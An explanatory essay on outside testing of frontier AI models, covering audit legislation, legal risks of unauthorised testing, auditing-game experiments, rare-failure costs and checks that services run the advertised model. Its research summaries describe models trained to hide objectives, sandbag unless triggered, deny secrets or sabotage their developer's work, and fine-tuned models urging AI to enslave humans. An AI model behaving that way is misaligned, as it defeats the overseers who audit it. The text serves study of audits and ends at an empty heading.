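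Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The statute lists academic institutions among the bodies that can be an "AI auditor", and the state may designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). A university could therefore earn this designation without any developer wanting to hire it. The main incentive for a company to be audited is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues the company over harm from its model.

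The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone conducting a covered audit in California must be registered, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years and turn down work where a financial or other interest could impair their objectivity. University researchers who send test questions to a chatbot and publish the results probably wouldn't need to register, because the law covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

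California may go further. In November a panel Newsom had convened recommended mandatory testing by state-licensed independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud, through a surcharge on auditors' fees. That would help universities run open-weight models but wouldn't give them access to closed ones.

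New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies to large developers from January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and it gives academics more to read but no right to test models.

The most demanding American text is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would require a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, to hire a third party every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The second check matters more because a company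 can fully follow a weak framework.

The IVO would get timely access on request to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needed. The company could impose only narrow security rules. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, describing any material limit on its access. The company would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Refusing access could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation.

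Academics would benefit mostly by reading the published reports, although the bill exempts the versions sent to the government from freedom-of-information requests. An IVO could also subcontract part of its work to an organisation with special expertise, which is the most likely way for a university laboratory to gain access. The laboratory would have to meet the IVO's rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, which could exclude departments that take money from AI companies. The bill also bars anyone with a financial interest in the developer from conducting the annual compliance audit, which might rule out a university whose endowment holds shares in that developer.

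President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force or penalties, and it does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

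On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but there is no deadline for the auditors' work. Under Cen and Alur's definitions, these auditors will be external rather than third-party because the companies hire them. A company could appoint a university, but the accord gives it no particular reason to and does not require auditors to publish anything.

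Government testers also get access by agreement, and they get more of it than academics do. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of the most powerful models. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House would share its details only with a select group of companies. Academics therefore can't check what the government tests for or repeat its tests.

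### Testing without permission

The main US law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it lets companies sue for their losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

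A federal district court had taken a similar view a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr*. The academics who brought the case wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job-seeker profiles, which would have breached the sites' terms, and the judge found that this would not be a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a researcher with a valid account who types prohibited prompts into a chatbot probably commits no offence, though neither case concerned AI.

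A researcher's legal risk rises after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook's systems after Facebook had expressly told it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension is closer to that situation than one who only breaks a rule about prompts.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. A study of whether a model gives worse medical advice to uninsured people does not easily fit that definition. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a developer could still sue under the Act or for breach of contract.

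Researchers could also face a claim under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Before the round that ended in 2024, there was an exemption for security research, but its wording left it unclear whether tests for bias or harmful output were covered. In that round, petitioners asked for an exemption that would cover research on the trustworthiness of generative AI.

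A group of academics, including some who wrote the safe-harbour paper, filed a joint comment in support. They argued that fear of liability and of losing access deterred independent research into these systems. The Justice Department's computer-crime section also backed protection for good-faith research on harmful outputs. Rights-holders' groups opposed the request.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, following the Copyright Office's advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles, which came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. A developer could still enforce its terms, suspend a researcher's account or refuse to open one. The Office also doubted that common techniques, such as writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards, amounted to circumvention.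 It suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

If the Office is right about prompts, most black-box testers never needed the exemption they were refused, although a court could disagree. The Office's reasoning also supports Longpre and colleagues' view that researchers need promises from the companies themselves. The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027, when the next round of decisions is due.

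The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed. Its auditing provisions offer no equivalent protection to an academic whom a developer sues over an unauthorised test.

### When a government closes access

Governments can also take access away. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, the restricted model that had worried officials since April. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued the export-control order on foreign nationals that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone until 1 July.

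US export controls can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An order aimed at foreign nationals could therefore affect a German doctoral student in Boston as well as a professor in Berlin. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, American citizens could have kept testing Fable 5 while their foreign colleagues in the same laboratory could not. A group that was halfway through a study on 12 June lost almost three weeks, and appealing to Anthropic would not have helped because Anthropic had not made the decision.

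The episode also exposes a weakness in the European rules. Most leading developers are American, and a developer that signed the Code probably can't give a European evaluator the access it promised if the developer's own government forbids it. The Commission can impose fines, but it too could end up demanding access that US law prohibits.

The FRONTIER Act would write this kind of power into law. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including for "particular persons or categories of persons". A final order would have to include written findings and the conditions for lifting it, so researchers abroad would at least learn why they had lost access and what would restore it.

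## Experiments that vary how much testers can see

Deeper access is worth seeking only if it helps testers find things they would otherwise miss. Researchers check this with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can give testers different tools and count how often each one works.

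### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that grades answers and has blind spots. The researchers taught a model about such blind spots and trained it to exploit them, so that it pursued high grades instead of good answers. They also trained it to hide this goal. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often.

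Four teams then examined the model without knowing any of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and could search its training data, which contained documents about the blind spots. The fourth team had only API access. It could collect odd answers about bottled water but had little evidence of what connected them.

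That explanation is plausible, but four teams are too few to prove it. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which it needed. The team may also have just been unlucky.

Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools (methods for making sense of a model's internal activity) found the objective in 13% of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Success depended on the data search and the interpretability tools, which is consistent with the API team's failure. However, Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the percentages may overstate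 the agent's ability.

### Reading a model's internals

Later experiments have been less favourable to interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models instead of one. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule.

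| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many varied openings for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's lines | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote the first words of many answers for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
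| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals, and no tool that read or altered its activations matched them. On the easiest models, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained hardest against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The honesty tool hurt performance most because it made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

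One of the 14 behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no internal tool helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

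In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar ranking with models they had trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Methods based on inputs and outputs worked best in every setting, and internal methods helped less.

Both groups call the most successful methods black-box, but an ordinary customer can't use all of them. Cywiński and colleagues include techniques that a standard API or chat website doesn't support, such as having the model continue a half-written user message. The results suggest that a developer could help outside testers a good deal by enabling a few extra input features, without sharing the weights. They don't show that a paid ChatGPT account is enough.

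A test of internal tools can also credit them with revealing something the model would have said anyway. To address this problem, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small open model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, for example, answering yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some copies learned to explain the rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently cite a false rule. An AI tester saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest, with or without one internal tool.

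When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients made predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Several popular techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can interpret, brought no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can improve a tester's accuracy. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information that the tool's reading carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the tester already has from the earlier answers, the explanation and the new question. If the reading only repeats what the model has already revealed in text, *I* is zero and so is the gain. Internal access should therefore matter most when a model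 describes itself falsely, which is also the case that worries auditors most. The gain in that case was small, at 3 to 5 points, though the models were tiny and the testers saw only ten answers.

In one medical study, queries alone were almost enough to find a model's flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained small models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by making the model underestimate the risk for one group of patients, and mixed in eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only request predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two neural networks, the researchers also let it see the weights, but its description of the models barely improved.

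The result doesn't carry over to a chatbot such as ChatGPT Health. An auditor can cover 25 inputs fairly systematically, but a patient can describe chest pain in endless ways. The audited models also returned an exact score for every patient, which is closer to grey-box access than to a chat window. Many of the auditor's reports were also false alarms. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of those described real problems that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A script written for the task by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24 flaws.

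### Retraining the model

Access to a model's internals also lets testers change it. Casper and colleagues emphasize this in their 2024 argument that black-box access is not enough. Developers usually deal with a dangerous ability by training the model not to show it, and the ability can return after a little more training. A tester who can only send prompts may therefore mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

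In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about suppressed abilities. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and produced 65 versions of it using eight published methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of attack on the models' inputs and six that altered their weights or activations. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 25%.

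| Stage | Score on the hazardous-biology test |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After the best-scoring removal method | 26% |
| After the best attack on the inputs | 28% |
| After the best attack on the weights or activations | 66% |

Someone with only the API would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed input attacks that the rest of the group hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models.

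Customers of a closed model can't alter its weights, so what fine-tuning brings back may never reach them. Che and colleagues answer that tampering results help predict how a model will respond to untried input attacks. In their data, adding tampering results to a forecast based on other input attacks raised its correlation with the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain. The 66% figure makes more sense as a cautious upper estimate, and as a direct measure of the danger if somebody steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning. All 65 models were derived from one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

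The UK institute found a similar advantage for retraining when it studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game with five models. A red team had trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the testers. A blue team of three or four people had the weights from the start. In the first phase, it could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

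| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. The probes detected deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged harmless models, and the team didn't trust the probes.

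When the team trained Cedar on a single correct worked example, its scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The same training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

The blue team also ran out of time. It never trained Yew, and it never trained Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have judged both models correctly if it had done so. The first phase gave four people a working week each. Outside evaluators had about as long with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without access to its weights. The 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests would have left time for the missing training runs.

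Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their red team also directly trained models to underperform, which may have made the sandbagging harder to spot than if it had arisen by accident.

Academics don't need the weights to retrain a closed model if the developer sells fine-tuning through its API. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers that contained security holes and did not point them out. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. *Nature* published a version of the work in January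 2026.

Nobody could have found this by prompting the ordinary GPT-4o, because the behaviour appeared only after the extra training. Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in open models, so they could have discovered it without OpenAI, but they needed the API to show that it affected a leading commercial product. OpenAI's researchers, who had the weights, later traced the change to particular features inside the model, which outsiders couldn't do through the API.

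Researchers can repeat the study on a newer closed model only if the developer offers fine-tuning for it. The developer can also screen the training files, and a sensible filter would probably reject a file full of deliberately insecure code.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments use models with deliberately planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a great deal with how researchers trained the flaw in, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find natural ones. AuditBench shows the first problem. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

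These experiments could overstate or understate how easy it is to find flaws in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, so a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose from ordinary training. On the other hand, few real models have had a red team working full time to disguise their flaws.

The most encouraging result for testers comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations. One person, given two hours to identify the saboteurs, sorted all five models correctly. The program's summary report had flagged only one of the three saboteurs,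 and he caught the other two by reading the conversations the program had scored as most worrying.

The auditor, Samuel Bowman, is an author of the study and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. He knew what Anthropic's internal work looks like, and the saboteurs misbehaved mostly on that kind of work. Treutlein and colleagues found that a tester without realistic examples of it would struggle to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models. An outsider with the same API but no such examples could well have cleared all five. This supports sharing information with testers more than it supports sharing weights.

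Anthropic's involvement goes well beyond that study. Samuel Marks, the first author of the original auditing game, also co-wrote the AuditBench, secret-keeping, sandbagging and saboteur papers. This makes the methods easy to compare, but it also means a few people at one developer have shaped much of the evidence on what outsiders need to see. The finding that internal tools add little is convenient for a company that keeps its weights private. Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University independently came to a similar view, which makes bias a less likely explanation. Most of the other experiments used open-weight models because the researchers needed to alter the weights. Only the developers of the strongest closed models can currently find out whether internal access would help more on those models.

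### The price of a rare failure

Many failures are frequent enough that testers can find them without any of these tools. If a triage system misses half of all emergencies, a few hundred conversations will reveal it. For rare failures, the kind of access matters a lot, as the arithmetic shows.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 times. The chance that one answer is fine is 0.9999, so the chance that *n* answers are all fine is 0.9999 to the power *n*. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs this number to fall to 0.05:

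*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 answers to a single question. If each answer is 500 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers charge) and output costs $15 per million tokens, the answers cost $225, plus a little for the questions. The $1,000 in credits that Anthropic offered testers in 2024 would cover four such questions. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the developer charges for those too, the cost rises to about $2,475 per question, which is more than the whole grant.

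Real studies include many questions. Repeating each of Mount Sinai's 960 conversations often enough to catch a one-in-10,000 failure would cost $216,000 at the lower figure, more than a fifth of OpenAI's $1 million NAIRR gift for safety research.

Someone also has to read the answers. A tester should expect about three bad ones among 30,000, and an automated grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would add about 300 false alarms. Even if the tester finds three bad answers, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400.

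Log-probabilities can eliminate most of these queries when the failure has a fixed form. If a tester tells the model to reply with one letter, where A means "go to hospital now" and D means "stay at home", a single query can return the probability of D. A log-probability of −9.21 means a probability of one in 10,000. The same method works for a fixed phrase, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. One query replaces 30,000 and gives the tester the failure rate itself instead of a few observed failures.

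This fails in several common situations. A chatbot can tell someone to stay at home in thousands of ways, and the probability of one phrase doesn't cover the others. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of D depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run, so the tester has to sample the reasoning and average the results. Many APIs list only the most likely options at each step, so a one-in-10,000 option may be missing. Log-probabilities also don't help when the failure depends on a rare question instead of a rare answer, because the tester still has to think of the question.

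In *importance sampling*, the tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often. The tester scores each failure as its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one, and scores each good answer as zero. The average score estimates the real failure rate. A few hundred answers may be enough if the altered version fails in the same ways as the real one. But the tester needs the probability of each whole answer under both versions and a way to make the altered one, which usually requires fine-tuning access or the model's weights.

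### What the developer risks

Log-probabilities can also reveal information that a model's developer wants to keep secret. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary API access was enough to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run a copy, but OpenAI had not meant to publish it.

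The researchers warned the companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder. The changes also limited testers, because the features behind the leak had let them work out the probability of an answer that wasn't on the API's short list. The one-letter test needs that probability when the failure is very rare. Charnock and colleagues cite the episode as a real drawback of grey-box access, but argue that developers can manage the risk.

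Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to give testers deeper access while limiting the risk that the model's weights leak. One is a research API that runs the tester's analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. The tester could first develop the analysis on a mock model with full access, then submit it to run on the real model. Deciding which results are safe to return is hard, because some calculations that look harmless would let a tester reconstruct the weights. Developers and testers would therefore need someone to settle disputes over particular requests.

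A second way is review on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. The third way is legal protection, such as the confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules that apply to financial auditors, who routinely see secrets. An AI company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly hire them and gain their knowledge.

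Secure enclaves are a technical way to provide similar protection. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer could load a model into one and the tester could load questions. The tester would get the answers without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the questions. This would solve a problem with registration schemes, which let a company learn in advance what its critics plan to test. But Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before they can handle very large computations.

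Developers have hardly tried any of this with outsiders. Charnock and colleagues looked for outside white-box tests of closed models and found none. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

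They do think companies could start with simpler measures now, such as showing sensitive documents on site to a few members of an audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A specialist auditing firm can organise its work around this, but a university group would have to send someone to the company's offices, perhaps for weeks. That person might learn things about the model that they could not publish or tell their co-authors.

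## Measurements of live services: is the tested model the one named?

In the auditing games, the organisers built the models and knew which one each team was testing, but a researcher who uses a live service knows only the model's name. She will report her results under the name "GPT-5" even though the provider may have updated the model since last month, compressed it to save money or put a filter in front of it, and an unofficial reseller may be running a different, cheaper model.

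### Changes under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its steps on these questions in about 640 characters, but the June version typically gave a bare yes or no, although it was prompted to think step by step. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and better at questions that required it to combine several facts.

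Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this did not show GPT-4 was getting worse, as many people had concluded. The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they concluded that every version was guessing. GPT-4 had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" in March to nearly always guessing "composite" in June.

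Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results are probably compatible, because the tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two fairly large primes, which are hard to recognize as composite. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and about 95% of the composites in their range have a prime factor below 30. Many are even or end in 5, so a model can reject them without a full primality test. Both groups agree that in June GPT-4 answered "composite" almost every time.

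The reply's more lasting point is its distinction between capability and behaviour. A chatbot acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models. Developers then fine-tune it cheaply and often, which changes the abilities it displays. Chen and colleagues' programming test shows the difference. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so the answer no longer ran as written and counted as a failure, even if the code itself was right. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, a co-author of the study, said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

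The distinction between what a model can do and how it behaves matters when testing whether it could help build a weapon, because a hidden ability can come back. It matters much less for a study like Mount Sinai's, because a patient with chest pain is affected by how the model behaves.

Chen and colleagues could name the versions they compared because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots. But a provider can also offer a model under a general name and switch that name to a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same general name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. A paper based only on the first test would have been out of date within two months, possibly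 before it was published.

Some of the difference between two tests is always noise. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same questions on the same version of each model, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. A tester needs a baseline like this before calling a change drift. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that none of the earlier drift studies it reviewed reported the smallest change its method could detect.

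### Testing whether two services run the same model

A language model can answer the same question differently every time, so reading a few answers won't show whether two services run the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead compare many answers from a copy they trust, such as the Llama weights that Meta publishes, with many from an *endpoint*, the address at which a company serves a particular model. They send both the same 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, and collect about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each.

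Next they take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Call the average count *A* for two answers from the trusted copy, *B* for two answers from the endpoint, and *C* for one answer from each. Leaving out some scaling, the test statistic is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

If both sides run the same model, a mixed pair is as similar as any other pair, so *D* is close to zero. If answers from the same side match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match at only 7, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the tester can randomly split all the answers into two new groups and recalculate *D*, repeating this many times. If the real *D* is larger than nearly all the recalculated values, the two sides differ.

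Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change, and did worst on the mildest compression. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the new training data was unrelated to the test prompts.

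In the summer of 2024 the researchers ran their test on 31 commercial endpoints, at nine companies, that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The threshold was strict enough that the researchers expected less than one false alarm among the 31. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's version about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed that they had changed anything that would affect the output. Together AI, which Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded, passed every test. The paper declares the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

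A different model isn't always worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a programming test. But if an academic ran a Llama benchmark through one of those 11 endpoints, the published score might not be reproducible with Meta's weights.

The method is weaker for closed models, because no outsider has a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-5. The best available reference is an earlier sample from the same service. The test can then show that the service has changed since that sample was taken, but not that the earlier service was the model the developer described in its own report. No audit in the study cost more than $1, so a group starting a six-month project could save a few hundred answers on the first day and compare them with new ones on the last.

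### Unofficial resellers

Some researchers use resellers instead of the official service. OpenAI's API, for example, isn't available in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are steep for a doctoral student. Resellers advertise the same models without regional limits, often at a discount, and researchers only have to change one web address in their code to use them. Developers' terms prohibit the practice.

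Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial API resellers in the code that researchers had published with papers at two large 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used one. By tracing the resellers' addresses through other people's code, they eventually found 17 resellers in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Zhang and colleagues object when a paper attributes results to a named model and nobody can check which model produced them, but they don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself.

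They then bought access to the same eight models from three popular resellers and tested all 24 endpoints. One check was *fingerprinting*, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but only loosely.

The 11 failures are not equally strong evidence of substitution. Four pointed to another developer's model, including two resellers' "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" that resembled a small Qwen model. The other seven pointed to a different model from the same developer. In two of those cases it was a bigger, more expensive model, which a cheating reseller has no obvious reason to supply. Some of the seven may be mistakes by the fingerprinting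 method. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in 24 honest endpoints. But their test covered only three models, and they had based its substitutions on the ones they had just found. The evidence that resellers supplied GLM-4-9B as "GPT-5" is much more convincing than the exact total of failures.

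The worst result came from reseller endpoints that passed the identity check, with fingerprints matching Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly. The model sold under that name scored about 37% at all three resellers, and on a legal test it trailed the official service by more than 40 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, though they can't rule out other causes, such as truncated prompts. A medical school that tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have mistaken the reseller's results for Google's and reported that Google's model was dangerous.

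Errors can also make a model look safer than it is, and a researcher can't correct for an error without knowing its direction. With one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With a different attack, GPT-5 mini looked less safe at one reseller, scoring 0.04 there and 0.02 officially.

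Across the 24 endpoints, a reseller's price had no detectable relation to how far accuracy fell, although the sample is small. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 resellers in depth, so the 45.83% isn't an estimate for the whole market. They recommend official access wherever researchers can get it, lower academic prices, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries.

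### Fable 5's hidden limits

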